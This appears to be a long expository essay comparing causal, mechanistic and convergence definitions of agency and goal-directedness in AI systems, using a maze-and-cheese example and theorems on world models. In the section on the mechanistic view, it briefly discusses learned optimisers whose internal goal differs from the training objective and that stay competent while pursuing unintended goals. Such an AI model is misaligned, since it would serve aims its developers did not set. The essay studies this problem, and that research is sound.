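2. Separate ends from means. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so the mouse's response to the cheese distribution does not depend on anything beyond the cheese.
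3. Check that the policy responds because of its consequences. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, its policy should stop responding to the cheese distribution too.
4. Label the choice as a decision, because its mechanism passes these tests, and the cheese as the utility it serves. Decisions and utilities that these responses connect belong to one agent.

Unlike maximum entropy goal-directedness, this procedure does not need a list of candidate goals, but the experimenter still has to choose the variables. If she left out the cheese, the procedure would label the mouse's position as the mouse's utility.

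Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct model under five assumptions. These include that the agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can set every mechanism however she likes. Neither holds for real mice in real laboratories. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions, but it may also label other things as decisions. It also fails if two agents share one utility, so a person and a robot assistant with the same goal are identified as a single agent.

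Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, restate the definition relative to a utility function. A system is an agent for that function if its policy is a best response whatever the other mechanisms are. By this definition, everything is an agent for a constant utility function, because any behaviour is optimal when all outcomes are equally good. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes a rock, whose behaviour is the same in every setting.

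### Inherited agency and proper agents

Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. Suppose someone changes a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But if its designers had known what the heater would do, they would have built the thermostat differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, and Kenton and colleagues count that combination as an agent.

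They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a training procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. The training process is an agent, but the network it produces generally isn't, because the network's policy no longer changes. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

The causal view differs more from the behavioural view than its definition suggests. Imagine two identical lookup tables, one that an engineer filled in to reach the cheese and one that a random number generator happened to produce. If identical behaviour means identical goal-directedness, as Shimi claims, both tables have the same goal. On the causal view, neither table is an agent by itself, and only the engineer's table inherits agency, because only the engineer would have written different entries for a different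 maze.

Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, extended the idea in comments on a forum summary, *Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton (2022). Ryan Carey, who had worked with Everitt on causal models of incentives, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects the agency of evolution, just as the thermostat reflects the agency of its designers. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. He counted humans as proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but thought the ant probably wasn't quite one. Everitt described his thoughts as half-developed and gave no formal definition.

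Some such distinction seems necessary, because tools inherit agency too easily. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues model a thermometer and whether its readings are correct, leaving out the blueprint. Their procedure labels the thermometer as a decision that optimises correct readings, since its makers would have produced a different one for a different temperature scale. They find this reasonable, because somebody did decide what kind of thermometer to make. But the same is true of any well-designed tool, including the clock that Rosenblueth and colleagues excluded from purposeful behaviour, so when we find that a tool inherits agency, we learn mostly about its maker.

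Inherited agency can also suggest the wrong goal, as with the network trained with the cheese always in one corner. Training would have produced a different network if the engineer had put the cheese elsewhere, so the causal test correctly identifies cheese as what the training process optimises for. But the finished network's goal may be to reach the corner.

### Who adapts, and how quickly

Suppose that someone reverses the controls in the maze, so that "left" moves the system right and "right" moves it left, and the description of the maze doesn't mention this. The systems that could adapt differ from one architecture to another:

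| System | What adapts | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | The engineer | When she rewrites the entries |
| Network with fixed weights and no memory | The training process | In another training run |
| Network that keeps learning | The network and its learning rule | Over further trials |
| Language model | The model with the text of the current run | Possibly within a few moves |

The search program has the same limitation as the table. It can plan a route around a closed corridor because the description shows the corridor, but the effects of each move are fixed in its code. If those effects change, it will keep making wrong moves until the engineer corrects the code. So a system that many people would call an agent because it searches over plans may fail the causal test when a change makes one of its built-in assumptions false.

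Of the three kinds of network, the one that keeps learning after deployment is most clearly a proper agent, at least for changes it can learn about. Kenton and colleagues work through a simpler learner, a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payouts. Its policy in the second round depends on what it chose and received in the first. If someone changes the payouts, the policy changes over the following rounds without the programmer's help.

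A language model's behaviour can adapt while its weights stay fixed. After each move, the scaffolding sends back the new position, so the text the model reads soon contains evidence that the controls are reversed. A capable model may notice and swap its moves, or a user can tell it about the reversal. The adaptation lasts only as long as that text remains available, unless the scaffolding saves notes for later runs. Over a longer period, the developer can adapt the model by retraining it.

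In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's four levels of adaptation, which are evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. They think language models probably reach the highest level, since people can teach them in the prompt. They suggest changing mechanisms over different timescales to see how quickly a system adapts, and measuring how effectively it adapts by its regret, which is how far its success falls short of the best achievable. On these measures, a language model might adapt faster than a network that keeps learning, or fail to adapt at all, depending on the change.

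It is harder to decide whether the language model's policy has changed. If the policy is a rule that maps all the text so far to the next move, it is as fixed as the weights, but if it maps a position in the maze to a move, it changed halfway through the run. The same problem arises for the mouse, because a rule that took all of the mouse's life experience as input would not have to change either.

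Carey made a similar objection. He agreed that the definition works once someone has sorted the variables into events and mechanisms, but doubted that there is an objectively right way to sort them in a physical system. Everitt answered that repetition provides a natural division, as in the bandit example, where whatever happens within a round is an event and whatever carries over between rounds belongs to the mechanisms. This seems to work for the language model if each move counts as a round. It would also work if each training run counted as a round, but then the agent would again be the training process. The two answers are compatible as long as anyone who calls the system an agent also gives the timescale.

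For a system built from several parts, the analyst must also choose how detailed a model to use. In an actor-critic system, the critic tries to predict the reward accurately, and the actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly. Neither optimises the reward directly, although the whole system appears to. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in the detailed model and one in a coarser model, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarser model is a valid simplification of the detailed one. They also prove that if the parts' policies respond to no other mechanism, the parts cannot together form a non-trivial agent, provided that the coarser model keeps all the information on which the combined decision depends. Under that condition, connecting several frozen policies doesn't produce a proper agent unless something in the system still adapts.

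### Three conditions for functional agency

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adapt the causal definition to AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They say that a system has functional agency if it meets three conditions:

- Action generation: it can use information from its environment to generate actions that serve some objective.
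- Outcome model: it can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
- Adaptation: when those relations change, it can change its behaviour so that it does at least as well towards the objective.

Functional agency is autonomy in choosing means, so a system can have it even if someone else sets its goals.

These conditions apply to the finished system, so a thermostat does not meet them, and its designers' agency does not count as its own. The second condition also requires an inner state with a particular role, which the original definition does not. This definition is therefore functional in the philosopher's sense, but not behavioural.

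Miehling and colleagues treat functional agency as a matter of degree. They rank a system's model of outcomes by what it covers, from correlations at the lowest level, to the effects of interventions, to imagined alternatives to past events. Adaptation ranges from contextual (using the current situation), to parametric (updating the system's own parameters), to reflective (reconsidering how to learn). They credit a language model with correlations and contextual adaptation, an autonomous car with a model of interventions and contextual adaptation, and some robotic grippers with parametric adaptation. They argue that interaction with an environment and with other agents can raise a system's level above that of its components, so a language model's rating may not apply once it has tools.

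The adaptation scale depends more on architecture than the three conditions do. It ranks a gripper that updates its parameters above a language model that adjusts within its context, even if the language model handles the same change better. The lowest level is also hard to distinguish from responding to an input. A car that brakes earlier on ice could be adapting its policy or following a fixed policy that takes road conditions into account. The thermostat also behaves differently on a cold day.

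### From thought experiments to predictions

The causal definition applies to any architecture for which we can say what the system's actions are and what would count as a change in their effects. Testing for adaptation during a run is fairly easy, since an evaluator can change how one of a language model's tools works halfway through a task and see whether the model acts differently. Inherited agency is much harder to test, because someone would have to repeat the training or design under different conditions. This is very expensive for a large model and impossible for evolution, so the test can often only be a thought experiment.

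The number of variables is another obstacle. zac_kenton estimated that the procedure's computing time grows with the square of that number, and suggested using fewer, coarser variables when it takes too long. He expected, without results to support it, that any agency present would still be found after this simplification, though the number of agents might change. Everitt thought practical algorithms were almost irrelevant because the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts. Carey thought the clear definition mainly showed how hard agents are to identify.

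The definition is most useful for prediction when it specifies what adapts and over what period. If a system has adapted to several changes during a run, we can reasonably expect it to look for new means when an old one fails, at least after similar changes. If it only inherits agency from its training or design, we should expect it to keep using the old means until someone retrains or redesigns it.

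Inherited agency can still affect what the next version does. Everitt and other researchers had proposed a recommender system that optimises predicted clicks, using a model of each user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly build such models from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the click data would change, which would change the predictions and then the recommendations. The system would therefore adapt to how it influences people, which its design was supposed to prevent.

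*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that a system whose regret stays low across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. We may therefore be able to infer something about a system's internals from how well it adapts to many different changes.

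## The mechanistic view: an agent is a system with the right inner parts

On the mechanistic view, a system is an agent because of the process that produces its behaviour. In the maze, the search program and the lookup table copied from it always make the same moves, but only the program compares routes before it moves. On this view, only the program is trying to reach the cheese.

The main reason to look inside a system is that its behaviour can mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a system may fail because it lacks an ability rather than a goal, and that a system that behaves as its makers want may have other objectives. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the best poker player at a table,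 who loses because of bad cards and would be underrated by an observer who saw only the result.

### A search and an objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective function. The system must also explicitly represent this function, which is the rule that assigns the scores. The search program qualifies because it tries out squares and checks each one for cheese. The lookup table doesn't qualify because it doesn't search. The trained network qualifies only if training produced this kind of search.

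Trained networks were the main reason for the definition. A training procedure is an optimiser because it searches possible connection strengths for ones that earn a high score. If the network it produces also searches, that network has its own objective, which may differ from the training objective. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, Hubinger discussed how the two objectives could differ and what would happen if they did.

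The definition deliberately excludes a bottle cap. A cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; its designers did. Daniel Filan introduced the example in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* and gives Abram Demski at least half the credit for it. He used it against definitions that count a system as optimising for an outcome if the outcome is better achieved than it would be if the system were absent or its parts were randomly scrambled. Under such a definition, the cap is an optimiser because the water would spill without it.

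In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan added that these definitions leave out some real optimisers. He adapted this from Frankfurt cases, thought experiments in which a person seems responsible for an act although she could not have done otherwise. For the maze, we could imagine an assistant who will carry the system to the cheese if the search program fails. The program never fails, so the assistant does nothing. But the system would have reached the cheese even without the program, so on the definition Filan criticises, the program doesn't optimise for reaching it.

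These cases count against one kind of definition by effects, but the behavioural definitions discussed earlier can rule out the bottle cap. A cap has no choice between actions, so its maximum entropy goal-directedness is zero. It also stays on only in a narrow range of conditions, whereas a machine with the goal of keeping the water in might make a new cap whenever one broke. The lookup table is a better example for the mechanistic view, because it passes every behavioural test that the search program passes. Filan holds that agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system", and only a case like the table separates his position from the behavioural one.

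### Ngo's six traits

Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles*, considers the definition by Hubinger and colleagues a promising start but finds two faults with it. It is unclear what "explicitly represented" means, or whether a human brain represents anything explicitly. The definition also fails to separate planners such as people from local optimisers such as the usual training procedure for networks, which improves a solution by small steps. Ngo proposes six traits instead:

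- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among plans by how good their outcomes would be.
- Scale: effects that are far away or far in the future can change its choice.
- Coherence: the whole system works towards the plan it has judged best.
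- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

Ngo treats each trait as a matter of degree and describes the list as a starting point. A calculator probably has none of the traits. A satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around congestion. The search program in the maze plans and compares outcomes, but it doesn't represent itself or consider anything beyond the maze. So it is clearly an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but only slightly an agent by Ngo's list.

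Ngo argues for looking at cognition partly because a system may be trying to reach a goal without taking the best actions. He thinks that identifying its goal then requires examining how it thinks. Maximum entropy goal-directedness allows for mistakes, but it models them as random slips that become rarer the more they set back the goal. Real mistakes can also be systematic. A chess beginner who always overlooks attacks by bishops will lose pieces in a regular pattern, and a measure that models mistakes as random might indicate that the beginner wants to lose them.

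In the comments on his essay, Ngo said that his account relies on a system representing the values of its choices rather than an objective function, and admitted that he didn't know how much of an improvement this was. One commenter replied that the six traits hide the difficulty about explicit representation without removing it. The account still needs a definition of what it means for a system to consider a plan or judge an outcome.

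### Goals as causes of behaviour

Ngo also replied to Shimi's argument that systems which always behave alike must be equally goal-directed. He compared goal-directedness to anger. We want to know whether people are angry partly to predict whether they will hit us, but an angry person may only fantasise about hitting someone, and a calm one may pretend to be angry. Ngo thought that defining anger by behaviour would miss much of this.

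His other example was AlphaGo. The full system searches through many possible continuations of a game and picks moves that do well in many of them. One component, the value network, estimates from a position which player is likely to win. Ngo pointed out that the value network is still very good at Go without the search, and that an observer would find it difficult to tell from the moves alone which of the two was playing. But he thought knowing which one was playing would help a lot in predicting moves in positions nobody had seen it play. The difference would presumably show in a position that depends on a long, exact sequence of moves, because the search could find the sequence by trying it, while the network could rely only on what it had learned from other positions.

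Shimi could accept all of this. If the two players choose different moves in some position, their behaviour differs, and he already agreed that people should use a system's internals to work out what it would do. Ngo answered that no one could build two generally intelligent systems that behaved the same in every situation unless both did basically the same thinking. The only exception would be an infinite lookup table, and he thought it was a mistake to fit everyday concepts to that. He compared it to telling a rocket engineer that her concept of length is faulty because an engine and a door handle would be equally long at the speed of light. This is a good reply for general intelligence but not for small systems, since someone could fill in a lookup table for a small maze.

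John Wentworth objected to Shimi's inference that, because safety depends only on behaviour, goal-directedness must too. He argued that this follows only if goal-directedness lies between behaviour and safety in the chain of causes. If goal-directedness comes earlier and causes the behaviour, it can predict safety without being definable by behaviour. For example, a patient's immediate danger might depend only on her temperature, and influenza might help predict that danger by raising her temperature, but nobody would define influenza as a high temperature.

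Wentworth added that the concept has a second use. Alignment aims at AI that does what people want, so it needs an account of what it means for a person to want something, and he found it much less clear that this account should be behavioural. He said he was still quite open to a behavioural definition and rejected only Shimi's argument for one. His reply also doesn't establish that goals are mechanisms of any particular kind, since a philosopher can define goals by their causal role, which also makes them causes of behaviour but doesn't require a search.

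### One machine, two classifications

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Mark Xu uses finite automata to show how a system can be one kind of thing judged by its behaviour and another judged by its mechanism. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, changes state after each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if any possible route ends in an accepting state.

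A nondeterministic automaton and a deterministic one can both accept exactly the strings of 0s and 1s in which the tenth symbol from the end is a 1, but the first needs 11 states and the second needs 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. Whenever the nondeterministic automaton reads a 1, it can guess that this is the tenth symbol from the end and count the remaining nine. The deterministic automaton can't guess, so it has to keep track of the last ten symbols.

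Mark Xu calls a machine nondeterministic by behaviour if describing it as nondeterministic is the simpler way to account for its inputs and outputs, and nondeterministic by mechanism if its transitions are in fact nondeterministic. The machine with 1,024 states is therefore nondeterministic by behaviour but deterministic by mechanism. He applies the same distinction to goals. Roughly, a system is mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a fairly compact part that holds the goal and an optimisation process that pursues it. The engineer could make the search program look for the exit instead of the cheese by changing one line, but in the lookup table she would have to rewrite a large share of the entries.

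Shimi questioned the analogy because nobody knows how to build a truly nondeterministic mechanism. Real machines are either deterministic or probabilistic. In a more practical example, one maze-solver searches, another uses good rules of thumb, and both behave alike. Shimi objected that they would behave alike only in the mazes used for training and testing. He is probably right about almost any real pair of systems, but this seems to support the mechanistic view. An evaluator only ever has a sample of mazes, so she needs to know about the mechanism to predict where the two solvers will differ.

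### Classifiers that look for goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera (a different Xu) tried to detect goal-directedness from the internal activity of language models, although they describe their definition as neutral about internal structure. They assumed that systems trained with sparse rewards, which come only occasionally, must consider distant consequences and so tend to be more goal-directed. They score a system's goal-directedness as p/(1 − p), where p is a classifier's probability that the system came from the kind of training expected to produce more goal-directed systems, so a probability of 0.75 gives a score of 3.

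Xu and Rivera trained copies of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on mathematics problems. A "dense" copy learned from its errors on every token (a word or piece of a word), and a "sparse" copy learned from one randomly chosen token in each text. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their internal activity. When tested on copies trained with a different set of problems, the classifier correctly ordered them by how many tokens they had learned from in each text (one, ten or all), even though its training had included no ten-token copies. They report accuracy above 70% for the dense training. The classifier also labelled a model trained by direct preference optimisation, a common method that gives one signal per text, as sparse with about 66% accuracy.

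So the type of training leaves traces that a classifier can recognise on new data, but these may not be traces of a goal. Learning from one random token is not much like pursuing a distant reward, and it gives a model much less to learn from, so the classifier may have detected how much each copy had learned. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up features of their training process, and they did not show that it works on other types of model.

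Xu and Rivera's tests in a simulated taxi game give further reason for doubt, although the classifiers examined policies rather than internal activity. Tree search, the textbook case of an inner search, produced policies that scored about the same as policies learned without it, though with less confidence. In another test, they changed 70 to 80 of a taxi's actions so that it got stuck in loops. The classifiers still rated it about as goal-directed as before, which Xu and Rivera take as evidence that the classifiers were not generalising properly.

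Rajcic and Søgaard identify a more general problem. Whoever trains such a classifier chooses examples of goal-directed systems and hopes it learns what they have in common. Without an exact criterion, nobody can check whether the classifier has learned this. Xu and Rivera also say they lack reliable examples to test against. A new architecture makes this worse because someone has to label new examples, and the labels presuppose a definition.

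Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used a second classifier to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, though they acknowledge that the classifier may be at fault. The experiment seems to offer little evidence about agency, because the small networks only sorted data points and did not choose actions to bring about an outcome.

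### Changing the goal, or watching the rule change

An experimenter who changes a system's inner states depends less on labelled examples. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervention tests to separate systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms for storing and stabilising information about a goal. In the maze, an experimenter might find an activity pattern that varies with the cheese's position, replace it with the pattern for another square, and see whether the network goes there. She could also disturb the pattern slightly and see whether it recovers. The paper presents measuring, locating and controlling goal representations in advanced AI as a research programme, so the approach has not yet been shown to work on those systems.

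Kagan and colleagues propose a condition that every agent must meet, although a system can meet it without being an agent. They sort systems by how they process information:

| Class | How the system turns inputs into outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | By a fixed response, without memory | A simple thermostat |
| II | By a fixed rule that also uses memory | A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past current or voltage |
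| III | By a rule that changes with the system's own activity | A memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity |

In symbols, a Class III system follows

R<sub>t</sub> = T<sub>t</sub>(I<sub>t</sub>) + noise, and T<sub>t+1</sub> = G(T<sub>t</sub>, R<sub>t</sub>)

I is the input, R is the response, T is the current rule, and G is how each response changes the rule. Only Class III systems can be agents. Kagan and colleagues simulated the three examples and plotted output against input for a repeating signal. The thermostat's points stayed on two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop each time, which indicates memory, and the adjusting memristor's loop gradually shifted.

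This evidence consists entirely of inputs and outputs, even though Kagan and colleagues offer the condition as a remedy for judging agency by behaviour. It's also hard to separate memory from the rule. The adjusting memristor changes its sensitivity according to fixed equations, so we could describe it as a Class II system with more memory. Carey's doubt about sorting variables into events and mechanisms applies here too. Kagan and colleagues put recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, in Class III, even though their weights may stay fixed while they run. They do not classify language models, whose class would depend on whether the text so far counts as memory or as part of the rule.

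Kagan and colleagues' condition also conflicts with Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. The search program applies the same fixed procedure to every maze, so it fails the condition for being an agent, but it clearly meets the definition of an optimiser. People who agree that agency depends on mechanism may therefore disagree about even the simplest planner.

### When an architecture lacks the named parts

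A new architecture might do the same work without the parts that a mechanistic definition names. Rajcic and Søgaard base this objection on multiple realisability, and add that even a single system may contain several procedures for pursuing the same goal. They also cite research by El-Gaby and colleagues in which the brains of mice tracked progress through a task, and infer that a mouse need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it.

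If a language model were solving the maze, the prompt might state the goal in plain English, and the model might write out several routes before choosing one. The goal and the search would then be explicit in the text, but someone who examined only the network might miss them. Under the mechanistic view, whether the system is an agent therefore depends on whether the text counts as part of it.

Defenders of the mechanistic view can reply by describing the parts more abstractly. Ngo uses "internal structure" to mean something above the level of physical implementation, such as the fact that AlphaGo searches through possible games. He considers architecture a poor guide to cognition, and predicted that even highly capable systems trained without a built-in model of their environment would end up planning with an implicit one. He also thinks a single network need not have all six traits, since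 a group of systems could have them together. "Search" could likewise mean any process in which a system evaluates alternatives and the evaluation affects what it does, whether this happens in a loop of code, in a network's layers or in written text.

This reply seems right, but it brings the mechanistic view close to a functional definition based on causal role. The view then differs only from purely behavioural definitions, because it still excludes the lookup table and the bottle cap. The abstract version is also harder to check, because anyone looking for an "evaluation of alternatives" in a network must first decide what pattern of activity would count as one.

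### Predictions about unfamiliar mazes

A mechanistic definition should apply to most new architectures if it is abstract enough, but one that names a particular search procedure applies only to architectures that contain it. The mechanistic view is weakest on measurement, because researchers studying a trained network need either labelled examples or an intervention on some state they have already identified, and they may have to start again with each architecture.

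If researchers could measure whether a network has the right inner parts, they could make predictions that a record of its behaviour does not support. Suppose two networks are trained on mazes with the cheese always in the same corner. One is a planner that has learned to aim for the corner and has a general method for finding routes. The other has learned many habits, such as turning right after a long corridor. They make the same moves in familiar mazes, so they get the same behavioural score. In a maze twice as large, with the cheese somewhere else, the planner would probably take an efficient route to the corner, and the network with habits would probably get lost. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems like the planner, which stay competent in new situations while pursuing a goal their makers did not intend.

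The prediction requires knowing what the system's goal is, not just that it has one. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They conclude that a goal depends partly on the environment and need not be fully inside the system. But the inner description is more useful for predicting what the mouse will do, because it suggests that the mouse will also go after a yellow sponge.

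## The convergence view: success at many goals forces similar inner structure

The convergence view holds, roughly, that capable systems that behave like agents also have the inner parts of agents. If so, functional and mechanistic definitions would rarely conflict over such systems. On this view, a system that succeeds at enough different goals must contain certain information about its environment, whatever its architecture, so an evaluator can learn something about its insides from its behaviour alone. Several theorems support a version of this claim, but they cover only the information a system contains, and most mechanistic definitions require more.

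### Garrabrant's question

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He thought the question was not well specified and mostly expected the answer to be no, but he thought that trying to make the implication true could help settle what both terms should mean. He suggested that an agent-like architecture might have a world model and a goal, and search for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. A world model is information in a system that can be used to predict how actions will affect its environment. Agent-like behaviour needs a separate definition, because if it just means "behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce", the answer is trivially yes.

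The lookup table copied from the search program behaves like the program but has no model and does no search. Garrabrant denied that such a table is a direct counterexample, because there may be no way to produce one without using an agent-like architecture to find the entries. A program that prints every possible table would not be a counterexample either, since someone would still have to pick out the table that behaves like an agent. He therefore extended the conjecture to say that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be an agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to somebody's attention.

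This extension resembles inherited agency on the causal view, and it also lets very many systems count as agents. One example in the discussion of Garrabrant's question was the Sphex wasp, which responds to the same stimulus in the same way every time. If the wasp fits the conjecture because evolution "searched" among its ancestors, then almost any process that yields information about outcomes is a search, and the world model may be spread over all the places where those ancestors lived. Garrabrant was willing to include evolution, but suspected that it could not produce much more than wasp-like behaviour on its own.

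### The good regulator theorem and the doorstop

Garrabrant wanted something similar to the good regulator theorem, a result from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. The standard example, also used in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, is a thermostat that responds to random changes in the outside temperature. Conant and Ashby concluded that engineers have no reason to design a regulator without first building a model of the system.

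Conant and Ashby's proof supports much less than this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule a model, but the rule may give the same response to every state, like a heater that always runs at the same power. John Wentworth says in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics. Thobani (2024) similarly objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the definition of an internal model is so permissive that it covers systems that don't use one.

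*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a new version of the theorem, under which even a doorstop has a model. The doorstop's model is trivial because it doesn't depend in any interesting way on the doorstop's state, whereas a detective's model of a case changes with every clue. Any theorem that covers all good regulators has to cover doorstops too, so success at a single easy task implies almost nothing about a system's internal structure.

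### How a system's choices reveal a world model

Richens and colleagues therefore assume that the system succeeds at many goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The system always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence, so "reach the cheese, then return to the start" has depth 2. The system is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far and outputs an action. For every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. At δ = 0.1, a system must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best possible policy achieves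 80% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the system works inside or how it was trained.

Suppose that a junction in the maze is icy, so that a step up from it lands on the next square with some probability p and otherwise slips elsewhere. An experimenter can find p from the system's choices without measuring the ice:

1. She gives the system an either-or goal that involves four attempts at the step. If it starts with one particular move, it must then land on the next square at most k times out of four. If it starts with a different move, it must land there more than k times.
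2. The system can take as long as it likes to return to the junction after each attempt, so the best possible chance of success depends only on p, k and the choice of first move.
3. She repeats the question with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes the first move each time. She never has to let the system carry out the attempts.
4. The value of k at which the system switches from "more than k" to "at most k" is close to the typical number of successes. Dividing it by four gives an estimate of p.

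If p is 0.75, the chances are as follows:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.996 | More |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | More |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | More |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.32 | At most |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | At most |

A perfect system switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of exactly 0.75. This is partly luck, because a perfect system would switch at k = 3 for any p between about 0.61 and 0.84. With 20 attempts it would switch at 15, which narrows p to between about 0.72 and 0.77.

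An imperfect system may choose wrongly when the two chances are close, so its switching point is less informative. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is nevertheless at most

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For p = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the formula bounds the error at about 0.75 at depth 2, 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. The bound at depth 2 is useless, since no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be wrong by more than 0.5. A goal with N attempts has depth 2N + 1, so depths 51 and 201 correspond to 25 and 100 attempts.

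Competence at long goals makes up for a high failure rate. A system with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9) must still contain an estimate of p accurate to within about 0.16 if it maintains that standard up to depth 201. The bound is less informative for rare events, which is a serious limitation for anyone worried about rare accidents. If p = 0.005 and δ = 0.1, the error bound at depth 201 is about 0.007, larger than p itself. A system that treated the event as impossible would still make the best choice in every either-or goal with 100 attempts, because the event has about a 61% chance of never occurring in those attempts.

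Systems that pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model of this kind. Richens and colleagues consider a system that is optimal for every goal it has to reach on its next step. It needs to know which action makes the target most likely, but not how likely. Right is better than left whether the chances are 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.9 and 0.1. Their proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal whatever those effects are. A system's choices among immediate outcomes therefore can't rule out any value of p.

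### Recovering a model that was already there

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained systems on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten systems for each amount, and compared the probabilities they extracted with the true ones. The table gives the average error for some of the combinations:

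| Maximum depth setting | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every system failed completely at some of its goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The estimates still improved with training and with goal depth up to 50. Longer goals made little difference, presumably because most of the remaining error was in what the systems themselves had learned. The average error of 0.03 is hard to judge without knowing which outcomes it covers. Estimating zero for everything would give an average error of 0.05 if the average covers all 20 states, but at least 0.2 if it covers only the outcomes that can occur, of which each action has at most five.

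The experiment's main weakness is that it tested only model-based systems, which learned an explicit model from their training data and planned with it. The extraction procedure used only the systems' policies, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a world model from behaviour, even when the systems break the theorem's assumptions. But it doesn't test whether a system built without an explicit model, such as the network in the maze, would have learned one anyway.

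### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues also assume that the system never acts at random and that it observes everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Random choices make the estimates worse, and the proof works only for failure rates below one half. This limit arises because a system that tosses a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k", and then acts as well as possible, succeeds half the time. The best possible chance of success is never more than 1, so the system always achieves at least half of it, even though its choices give no information about p.

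Cifuentes extends the result to hidden states and proves that it holds even if every state looks the same to the system. This works because the goals have no time limit. By moving at random, the system will eventually return to the junction and take the right step there, so it doesn't have to know where it is. It only has to make the right first move, which depends on p. The goals also refer to the real states, so the system can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, a system that couldn't tell any states apart would not need to know the probabilities. He also thinks the result might not hold if there were a penalty for taking too long.

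The theorem depends heavily on artificial goals. A system that met the theorem's conditions in a completely dark maze would be good at making bets about the maze, but it might have no better way to reach the cheese than wandering around.

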